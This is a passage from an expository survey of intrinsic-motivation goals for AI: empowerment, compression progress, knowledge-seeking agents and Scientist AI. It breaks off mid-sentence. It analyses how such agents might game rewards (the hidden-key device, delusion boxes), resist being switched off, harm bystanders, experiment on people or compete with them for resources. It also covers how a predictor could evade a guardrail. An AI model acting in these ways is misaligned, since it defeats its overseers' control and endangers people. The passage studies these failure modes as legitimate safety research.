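Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots. Both copilots learned from a reward for landing, and one also received a small bonus for the player's empowerment, which the researchers estimated from how widely the lander's final positions varied in random trials. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that received the bonus and 17% of the time with the other. Players did not report significantly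 more control with the bonus copilot once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions.

If the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the spacecraft stable and easy to steer but prevented the player from landing. More generally, an AI that valued only options would have a reason to prevent many things that people want, such as marrying or finishing a book, because they involve giving up options.

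In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed an assistant that maximizes people's *effective* empowerment, which is the influence of the actions people actually take. The original measure of empowerment counts every action they could take. The aim is to help people reach the states they want, "not all states". Assistants trained this way helped simulated people in a cooperative cooking game and in a grid with obstacles.

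Effective empowerment gives less weight to options that people value but rarely use, such as the right to leave a country. It also depends on how varied a person's behaviour is, because the information that actions carry into the future cannot exceed the unpredictability of those actions. Someone who does the same thing every day therefore has an effective empowerment of zero, however free they are to do otherwise. An AI that maximized this measure might disrupt a contented person's routine.

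Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the link with predictability to an assistant for programmers. When programmers write routine code, their next words are easy to predict and they are making few real choices. The researchers used a language model to find the longest predictable stretch from a given point in code that people had written. They trained the assistant to complete that stretch and then stop, which leaves the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters.

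That is good evidence that people like assistants that leave decisions to them. It is weaker evidence about an AI that maximizes empowerment in the world at large, because the coding assistant could only suggest text, which the programmer could refuse.

### Harm to bystanders

An AI that raises one person's empowerment may lower someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in random five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the bystander was worse off.

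| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed bystanders in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of the goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user.

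The low figure of 27% is less reassuring than it looks. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing was rare because the assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment. An assistant with a more accurate model of bystanders might find freezing them more useful.

When the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, that empowerment rose in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and noted that nothing determines the right weights. Designers of a system for eight billion people would also face the choice of rule that Vidal and Delahaye left open for depth.

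These grids are tiny, and the simulated bystanders never learned to resist or object, but the conflict does not depend on the grids' size. When two people want to control the same doorway, budget or government, more control for one can mean less for the other.

### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of which ones matter. Suppose someone locked in a room has a screen that can show any of a million pictures. If they can tell the pictures apart, the screen provides about 20 bits of empowerment, while a door to a thousand different places would provide about 10. An AI maximizing empowerment would therefore provide the screen if it had to choose between that and unlocking the door.

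Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, proved results that fit this example. They asked whether a highly empowered state is a good place for an agent to wait before it learns its task. In a world with finitely many states, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well the agent can adapt, provided that the possible tasks do not favour some outcomes over others. If some outcomes are more likely to matter, a highly empowered state may not help at all. Ji and colleagues also showed that, in a world with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit stays as small as one likes. The guarantee doesn't cover people, because they care about some outcomes far more than others.

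Empowerment still protects people better than relative depth does. An archive can hold everything in h, but it has no empowerment because it cannot act, so an AI that maximizes human empowerment needs living people. The AI also has a reason to remove obstacles in their way, but no direct reason to relieve pain that leaves their options unchanged. How much of their freedom it protects depends on how it models them. Salge and Polani point out that the abilities a robot preserves depend partly on which human senses it models. A robot that represents a woman only by her position would protect her freedom to move but not her freedom to speak.

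Empowerment depends on what an agent can do and sense, so the AI could also raise it by altering people or replacing them with beings that have more limbs and sharper senses, unless its definition of "human" ruled this out. The goal Elon Musk suggested for AI in December 2026, maximizing humanity's freedom of action, would need a definition that did the same.

The measure also gives no special weight to people's control over the AI. If an off switch doubles the number of futures a person can bring about, it adds one bit. The AI could remove the switch and still increase the total by giving the person a second screen.

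## Compression progress: Schmidhuber's curiosity objective

The definition of empowerment refers to people, which gives an AI a reason to keep them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped invent the long short-term memory neural network, has proposed a goal that does not mention people, though he expects it to make an AI interested in them for a time. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) brings together work on artificial curiosity that he began in 1990.

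Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes and does, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record. It receives a reward for every bit it cuts from the encoding, and it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward over the rest of its life.

### How the agent earns its reward

Let h(≤t) be the agent's record up to time t, and p(t) the program it then uses to compress the record. C(p, h) is the number of bits that the record takes up when p encodes it. In its simplest form, the reward in the appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* is

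r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Both terms cover the same record, so the reward measures only how much the program has improved. The agent loses no reward when new data make the record longer.

Suppose the agent watches three screens that each show a million bits. One is blank, one shows static, and one repeats a block of 1,000 random bits 1,000 times. The agent already knows that the blank screen stays blank.

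| Screen | Code length before learning | Code length after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 50 bits | 50 bits | 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |
| Repeating block, when the agent first notices the repetition | 1,000,000 bits | 1,050 bits | 998,950 |
| Repeating block, an hour later | 1,050 bits | 1,050 bits | 0 |

The agent gets no reward from the blank screen, because its code for the screen is already about as short as possible, or from the static, because there is no shorter code to find. This answers the simplest objection to valuing information, since a disk full of random noise would give this agent no reward.

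A partly random source gives the agent reward only until the agent has learned its pattern. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, an agent that starts by using one bit per toss can learn to use about 0.47 on average. This saves about 530,000 bits over a million tosses, but more tosses of the same coin bring no further reward. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this limit.

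Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward for prediction errors. A year later he pointed out that such an agent would keep watching noise, which it can never learn to predict, and he began to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead. Trained networks that seek prediction errors still have this problem with noise. A 1995 version rewarded information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

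Schmidhuber also distinguishes beauty from interest. Data are beautiful to an agent that can encode them briefly, and interesting only while the agent is finding shorter ways to encode them. On this definition, anything the agent can fully understand eventually bores it.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains much of what people do for its own sake. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that lets us predict, and so compress, many observations of falling objects. Einstein's theory then accounted for deviations that Newton's did not explain. Schmidhuber said in a 2018 interview (*Juergen Schmidhuber*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that "all of science is a history of compression progress".

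Schmidhuber explains music in a similar way. A song heard ten times in a row bores a listener, and so does one whose rhythm and harmony are completely unfamiliar. The listener prefers a song whose pattern is new but learnable. A joke combines familiar ideas so that the whole is simpler to describe than the parts. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle, he saw himself grin in the mirror every time he improved, and later saw the same grin on his daughter when she first stood up.

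These are good anecdotes, but Schmidhuber called for experiments to go beyond them. He also set aside other pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) argues that even human curiosity doesn't fit the theory exactly, because people care far more about patterns in faces and relationships than about patterns in arbitrary data.

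Looks, who worked at Google, added that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically*, so a reward r that is t days away feels worth about r/(1 + t). Ten points today therefore feel worth more than 15 tomorrow (10 versus 7.5), but 15 points in eleven days feel worth more than 10 in ten days (1.25 versus 0.91). As a result, people tend to take quick rewards that they would have declined in advance. Looks suggests that they prefer works that have their discoveries spread out, even when something else would teach them more in total.

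Even if Schmidhuber is right that a drive for compression progress motivates human scientists and artists, they also feel hunger, affection and shame. An agent with only that drive might enjoy a symphony, in Schmidhuber's sense, and not care what happened to the orchestra.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to study people at first and later to leave them alone. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that they would be "super interested in us" until they understood life and civilization, and then much more interested in one another. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they would be fascinated with life, but that "once they understand it, they lose interest."

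He finds this reassuring and speaks of "protection through lack of interest". Most of the matter and energy that AIs could use is in space, and the rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, said that AIs that set their own goals would eventually spread through the galaxy, where humans could not follow. The episode description in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* attributes to him the stronger view that AI scientists will be motivated to protect life.

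Interest in a living thing protects it only weakly, because one can learn a lot about it by harming it. Schmidhuber's example of moral education is that we punish children who burn ants with a lens. The children are curious, so the ants' protection comes from the punishment. His framework allows a similar safeguard, since a designer can add external rewards and penalties to the reward for curiosity. But in the 2008 paper he concentrates on the case with no external reward, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

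An AI's lack of interest in humans would not be much better. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that being smarter than frogs doesn't make people want to exterminate them, and he made the same point about ants to the consulting firm BCG. But he conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many species. People drained the wetlands those species lived in because they wanted the land. An AI that begins on Earth would find Earth's materials closest to hand, and a maximizer that goes on to use the rest of the solar system has no reason to leave Earth alone.

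Schmidhuber also argues that we should mainly fear those who share our goals, because they compete with us for the same things. But agents with different goals can need the same land and electricity.

A curious agent would also be hard to correct. The objective in *Driven by Compression Progress* is the total reward expected before the end of the agent's life, and Schmidhuber notes that this accounts for the possibility of extending that life. An agent that expected to keep learning would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

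### The device with a hidden key

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he expected an AI with this goal to want science and art, and so to see people as natural allies. During questions after the talk, Yudkowsky described an easier way to get the reward. The AI could build a device that encrypts very simple data, shows the AI the result, and later reveals the key.

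For example, the device starts with a million zeros, picks a random 256-bit key and encrypts the zeros with it. The output looks like static, so the agent has to store all million bits. Then the device shows the key. If the agent already has the decryption program, it can replace the million bits with the key and the note "a million zeros", about 300 bits in total. This saves about 999,700 bits, slightly more than the agent earned for noticing the repeating block.

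The agent can repeat this with a new key as often as it likes. A machine that encrypts a billion bits a second would give it nearly a billion bits of reward per second. A book of 500,000 characters takes up about four million bits as plain text, so the agent could never save more than four million bits by understanding it, and the machine would give it that much reward in about four thousandths of a second.

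The problem becomes clear when we add up the agent's rewards over its whole life. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the total number of bits needed to encode each new observation when it arrived, minus the length of the final record. The agent therefore earns the most reward from data that look random at first and turn out to be trivial. Human science and art fit that description to some extent, but encrypted zeros fit it almost perfectly.

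Subtracting reward for every bit that new data add to the record would remove the incentive, because each device would then lower the agent's total reward by about 300 bits. But almost anything else worth looking at would lower it too, so the agent would do best by staring at a blank screen.

### Foresight and the cost of running time

The trick works only if the agent does not know the key in advance. If the agent chose the key itself, the key would already be in its record, and a good compressor could use it from the start. So the device has to draw the key from some unpredictable physical process and hide it from the agent for a while.

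It also takes foresight. An agent that looked only a moment ahead would get no reward from the static and move on. A far-sighted agent would keep watching because it expected the key. Expecting the key would not reduce the reward, since the agent can't shorten its record until the key appears. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), also by Schmidhuber, states that an optimal agent will focus on things that are still incompressible but will soon become compressible. The device fits that description, so the problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable.

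Looks credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and shows that the objection depends on how the agent measures code length. If only length counts and any program is allowed, the agent does not need to see the key. It can store the first few hundred bits of the device's output, along with a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces them. That code is about as long as the key, so learning the key saves nothing.

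But trying every 256-bit key would take longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber offers another measure that takes time into account by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The table gives the approximate saving for a million bits of output when a device reveals its key.

| How the agent measures code length | 256-bit key | 500,000-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the best code it can find without trying keys | 999,700 bits | 500,000 bits |
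| Length alone, with any program allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Length plus log of running time, with any program allowed | 250 bits | 500,000 bits |

Looks thought that penalizing running time would reduce the saving to about the logarithm of the key's length. That seems too low, because the search program has to store about as many bits as the key contains, and the penalty for its running time adds roughly as many again. The penalty does make devices with short keys useless to the agent, but the agent could build devices with long ones. Ignoring time removes the problem in principle, but Schmidhuber designed the theory for agents with limited computing power, and Looks points out that such agents cannot search through all the keys.

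Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered Yudkowsky's objection in print, although Looks thanks him for discussing the matter. The objection is hard to answer partly because finding a hidden key can be a real discovery. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber suggested that the apparent randomness of quantum physics might come from a short program, as the digits of pi do, and said that scientists should look for it. Finding that program would be a major achievement in physics, but the reward formula does not distinguish it from finding a key that the agent's own machine had hidden.

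### Two repairs

Looks proposes fixing the objective by weighting the data. The agent would get no reward for compressing pseudorandom sequences but some for compressing books, pictures of faces and other things people care about. Looks admits that this is less elegant than the original objective but thinks it may be more practical.

The weights would then provide most of the protection for people, much as Callicott's added duties did in the land ethic. They might also protect the wrong thing. An agent that earned its reward from pictures of faces could generate the pictures itself by a hidden rule and reveal the rule later. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify that the faces belong to living people, and probably that the people are well.

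Mittal and Gupta keep the data unweighted but measure the agent's progress on a fixed set of test data that the agent can neither choose nor inspect. The rewards then add up to exactly the agent's improvement on the test, so the agent gets no reward from a device unrelated to the test. In experiments with grid puzzles, the agent's progress on data it had selected itself was about 40 times its progress on the test.

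The agent must also lose reward whenever its performance gets worse. Otherwise it can forget something and be rewarded again for relearning it. In one experiment, an agent that did this repeatedly collected 1.42 units of reward while its true performance fell by 0.07.

Mittal and Gupta say that their result is not a safety guarantee. An agent that can build Yudkowsky's devices might also be able to read or replace the test data. Even if it couldn't, the total reward from a fixed test is finite. People would matter to the agent only while they helped it predict the test data, and after that it would have no reason to harm or preserve them.

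### How long does one source stay interesting?

If a curious AI protects people only while they interest it, their safety depends on how long that interest lasts. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past progress in compressing an object predicts further progress. They treat the agent's existing record and the new object as a single string, and consider the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. As the limit on steps rises, the program's length falls in sudden drops, each representing a discovery.

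In their theorems, the chance of another drop depends mostly on the *stagnation length*, the gap between the last drop and the point the search has reached, and hardly at all on the size and number of earlier drops. They measure this gap in bits, on a scale where each further bit allows vastly more computing time. Each extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance of another drop, apart from a factor that depends on the length of the string.

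These results depend on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

- Under the *length prior*, the string is like something a monkey typed at random. If another drop comes, the expected saving is only about two bits.
- Under the *algorithmic prior*, the monkey typed a program and the string is its output. If another drop comes, the expected saving is about half the gap between the current code length and the point the search has reached. When that gap is 100 bits, the overall expected progress is some 2,500 times as large as under the length prior.
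- The *speed prior* also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. It predicts almost no further progress, because a better code would probably have turned up already.

The first two results are discouraging for humanity. Even if the agent had made discoveries about people for centuries, those discoveries would count for very little if it had recently stopped making new ones.

However, the theorems do not establish when that would happen. Their time scale uses the *Busy Beaver function*, the longest time a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so a few more bits of stagnation can require more computation than the physical universe allows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran about 2.4 billion short programs in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. In these runs too, the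 longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained.

The theorems are also about a fixed string, but living people keep producing new material. An AI that had learned all it could from existing records of humanity could still learn from next year's conversations. This gives it a better reason to keep people alive than relative depth did.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some natural phenomena, such as living things and the weather, are an "almost endless well" of regularities. For these, a long history of discovery might suggest that there is more to find, though they have not yet found a prior that captures this. Humanity seems a good candidate. But they also mention the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed fractal, and Conway's Game of Life, both of which a computer can explore without any people.

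An agent that judged sources only by recent progress might ignore Yudkowsky's device, which shows no progress until the key appears. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow an agent to use what it knows about an object's content, and an agent that built the device knows that a large drop in compressed size is coming. To keep this agent's attention, people would have to provide more new regularity than its machines could produce with the same energy and materials.

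## Knowledge-seeking agents: theory and its safety results

Schmidhuber's agent earns its reward by shortening the record of what it has seen. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed an agent whose goal is instead to find out what kind of world it is in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI maximizes reward, which a teacher or some other source must supply. Orseau's agent needs no teacher, because its goal is to "entirely explore its world in an optimal way".

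No computer could fully run either agent, because both consider every environment that a program could describe. The evidence about them consists of theorems and experiments with simplified versions in small mazes.

### How the agent measures what it has learned

In this theory, an *environment* is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given what the agent has done and seen so far. The agent starts with a list of possible environments and gives each environment ν a weight w(ν), its probability that ν is the real one. AIXI, for example, uses a starting weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more. The agent's overall prediction for an observation e is the weighted average

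ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e),

where ν(e) is the probability that e would occur if ν were real. After seeing e, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). This is Bayes' rule. Environments in which e was likely gain weight, and an environment in which e was impossible drops to zero.

The agent's remaining uncertainty, Ent(w), is the Shannon entropy of its weights. The utility of an observation is its information gain, the amount by which this entropy falls:

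u(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e).

A single observation can have negative utility. If the agent is 90% sure of something and then sees evidence that brings it back to even odds, its utility falls by about 0.53 bits. But the expected gain from an experiment is never negative.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a murky lake contains fish and thinks the odds are even. It can drain the lake, run one sonar scan that is right nine times in ten, or toss a coin 20 times. The table compares each action's expected information gain with its expected surprise, which is the average of −log₂ ξ(e).

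| Experiment | Result if there are fish | Result if there are none | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the lake | Fish on the lake bed | A bare lake bed | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One sonar scan | An echo 90% of the time | An echo 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Twenty coin tosses | Any of about a million sequences | Any of about a million sequences | 20 bits | 0 |

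The coin tosses have zero information gain because every sequence is equally likely with or without fish, so the weights stay where they were.

### Surprise and information

Orseau's first agents maximized surprise. One had the utility −log₂ ξ(e) and another had −ξ(e), both of which are highest for observations the agent thought unlikely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such agents as "motivated to explore by an intrinsic desire for surprise". Maximizing surprise works in a world without chance, where an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that it fails once the world contains noise. In the lake example, a surprise-seeking agent would toss the coin forever. The same problem led Schmidhuber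 to stop rewarding prediction errors.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. It should also resist the device with a hidden key that Yudkowsky described as a problem for compression progress. If the agent is sure that the device draws its keys at random, it learns nothing about which environment it is in by seeing the key.

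Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared the agents in mazes that contained a dispenser with random payouts. When the dispenser's location was the only thing to learn, the surprise-seeking agents found it and stayed there, because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing in the maze. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. In another test, the information-seeking agent also had to learn the maze's layout. It found the dispenser early but ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

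### The delusion box

An agent that can act on the world can probably also tamper with its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modeled this with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's observations however the agent programs it to. They asked what four kinds of agent would do with one.

A reward-seeking agent would set the box to report the maximum reward at every step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects to average 0.5 without the box, Ring and Orseau's calculation implies that it would start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, would set the box to show that the goal has been reached. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct prediction, so it would use the box to feed itself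 a predictable sequence and observe nothing else.

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do any of this. It wrote the program in the box, so it learns nothing about the world from the output, and the box hides observations it could learn from. Ring and Orseau made this argument for the surprise-seeking version, and it applies equally to the version that seeks information gain.

This is an advantage over reward-seekers. Someone who rewards an AI for curing diseases has to worry that it will take over the reward signal and ignore the diseases. An AI that seeks knowledge would keep studying the world even if it could easily fake its results.

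Other agent designs can also have this advantage. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world rather than directly on its observations. An agent that wants people to be healthy would then gain nothing by showing itself pictures of healthy people. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

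Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They argued that a reward-seeker with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because once it controls its reward it has nothing else to gain. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it has to stay intelligent to choose informative actions, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for artificial general intelligence.

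They reached that conclusion by asking which agent behaves as its designers intended, not whether people are safe around it. A reward-seeker in a delusion box would have reason to deal with people only if they might interfere, while a knowledge-seeker would have that reason and would also want to study them.

### Why thorough explorers come to grief

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a certain guarantee of good performance is dangerous to the agent that has it. Their theorem concerns reward-maximizing agents that have to explore to find rewards. The guarantee, called *strong asymptotic optimality*, is that in every computable environment the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by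 doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

The result is relevant to knowledge-seekers because BayesExp and Inq, two of the best-known agents with this kind of guarantee, explore as Orseau's later agent does. BayesExp, for example, switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time.

Besides the guarantee itself, the theorem needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", that no course of action in the real environment secures nearly maximal reward for ever. The proof then runs as follows, with pressing a red button as the example:

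1. Suppose the agent stops pressing the button after some number of tries, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the next press, which brings maximal reward for ever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
3. Since the agent never presses the button again, it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the imaginary one it misses the maximal reward for ever, which breaks the guarantee.
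4. The agent therefore never stops pressing the button for good. The same holds for every computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring.

If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 presses is about one in 22,000, and that chance falls towards zero as the presses continue. The agent can escape destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself has lost a great many of its abilities.

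The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history, not only the agent's destruction. Any such event will either happen or become inaccessible. For example, if the agent keeps getting opportunities to kill everyone in a city, and would observe the result, then with probability one it either does so eventually or loses the ability.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it and accepted that he might be missing out. AIXI can make the same choice, because it lacks the guarantee. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though that time may never come. An agent that tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing should be about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try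 is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying it.

The theorem doesn't specify when its predicted outcome will occur, and an engineer can avoid that outcome by giving up the guarantee. It also doesn't apply directly to a pure knowledge-seeker, whose utility comes from its own beliefs rather than from a reward supplied by the environment. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where there would be little left to learn. But an experiment can kill its human subjects without trapping the agent.

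### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. When it keeps control, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, and the chance of handing over falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

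The tests of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. A trapped agent lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

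The result covers only the safety of exploration. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen, and it won't learn to avoid a harm from a mentor who causes that harm. Leaving exploration to a mentor also suits a pure knowledge-seeker poorly, because such an agent does nothing but explore and so would never act for itself.

Other researchers have proposed letting a human veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach where the human can recognize the danger, but they expect some dangerous plans to be too complex and unfamiliar for a human to recognize. Another proposal limits an agent to actions it can probably undo. If the agent's description of the world included who was alive, this rule would forbid killing. It would also forbid draining the lake and most other experiments that use something up.

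### What the utility does not forbid

The agent in the lake example preferred draining the lake to scanning it once because draining gave it more information. It gave no weight to harm to the fish, and it would give none to harm to people. If a fatal drug trial and a harmless one were equally informative, the agent's only reason to choose the harmless one would be that it could learn nothing more from dead subjects.

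That reason gives people some protection. An agent that maximized correct predictions would benefit if everyone lay still, but a knowledge-seeking agent that killed or sedated people would not learn what they would otherwise have done. It would therefore have reason to study people gently at first and to keep many of them alive.

But some questions about the human body can't be answered without harming people, such as how much of the brain a person can lose and still speak. With eight billion people available, the agent would lose very little information if one died. It would also have no reason to leave the others free. Biologists keep laboratory mice in identical cages because they can tell more easily what caused a result when nothing else varies, and the same is true of experiments on people.

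The agent would also want the means to run more experiments, such as laboratories, telescopes, computers and the energy to power them. Like Schmidhuber's agent, it could therefore compete with people for land and electricity, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

A knowledge-seeking agent scores highest if it becomes certain which environment it is in. It may never become certain, because no test can settle some hypotheses. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) gives the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Still, an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to gain only a finite amount of information over its life, and once it has learned what people can teach it, its utility function gives it no reason to keep them. In the maze, the information-seeking agent moved at random when it had nothing left to learn, which would be alarming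 if it controlled power stations.

### Scientist AI

One way to avoid these problems is to build a system that understands the world without having any goal, even the goal of understanding it better. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI can be dangerous in the way agents are only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could affect the world only by stating probabilities.

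The design combines a world model, which proposes theories of cause and effect to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, Scientist AI weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but it only reports its uncertainty instead of acting to reduce it. Asked about the lake, it would put the chance of fish at 50%, and it could add, if asked, that draining the lake would be more informative than a scan. People would then decide what to do, and they could take the fish into account.

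Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero's main result so far is a theoretical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument requires training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the predictor's score depends on how well it explains a fixed set of data and never on what happens after people act on its answers. The data must also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals and lies without adopting them.

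A guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor expects to raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. A predictor could get past it and cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove that, if both claims hold, training is unlikely to produce one.

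The proof depends on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test these assumptions. It also lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no algorithm for it. And it measures safety by what one could infer from the data, so the guardrail could miss a danger that the data do not reveal.

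Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety." Honesty would remove the risk that the system deceives its users, but an honest answer can still help someone build a weapon. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and gives bioweapons as an example. The 2026 argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor.

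The last of these exclusions is the most serious, because the leading AI companies are trying to build agents and LawZero is now working on agentic extensions too. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system to block harmful requests, but say technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Turning Scientist AI into a knowledge-seeker would be especially easy. Someone could ask which experiment would be most informative, have an automated laboratory run it, and feed the results into the next question. The second copy would then be the only part of the setup that checked for harm to people.

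## Curiosity rewards in trained systems: what experiments show

Researchers have trained many neural networks with forms of curiosity that take much less computation than Orseau's. They give each network a *curiosity reward*, a training signal for novelty, prediction error or learning instead of success at an outside task. Most of the early experiments used video games, where it is easy to see what a curious agent ends up doing.

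### Exploring without a score

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict what it would see next. If it had to predict every pixel, such an agent could stare for ever at leaves moving in a breeze. The researchers therefore trained one network to look at two successive frames and guess which action the agent had taken between them. This network learns to summarize a frame s as a list of numbers φ(s) that captures what the agent's actions can change, and it has no reason to include the leaves. A second network uses the current summary and the action to make a prediction, φ̂(sₜ₊₁), of the next summary. The reward is

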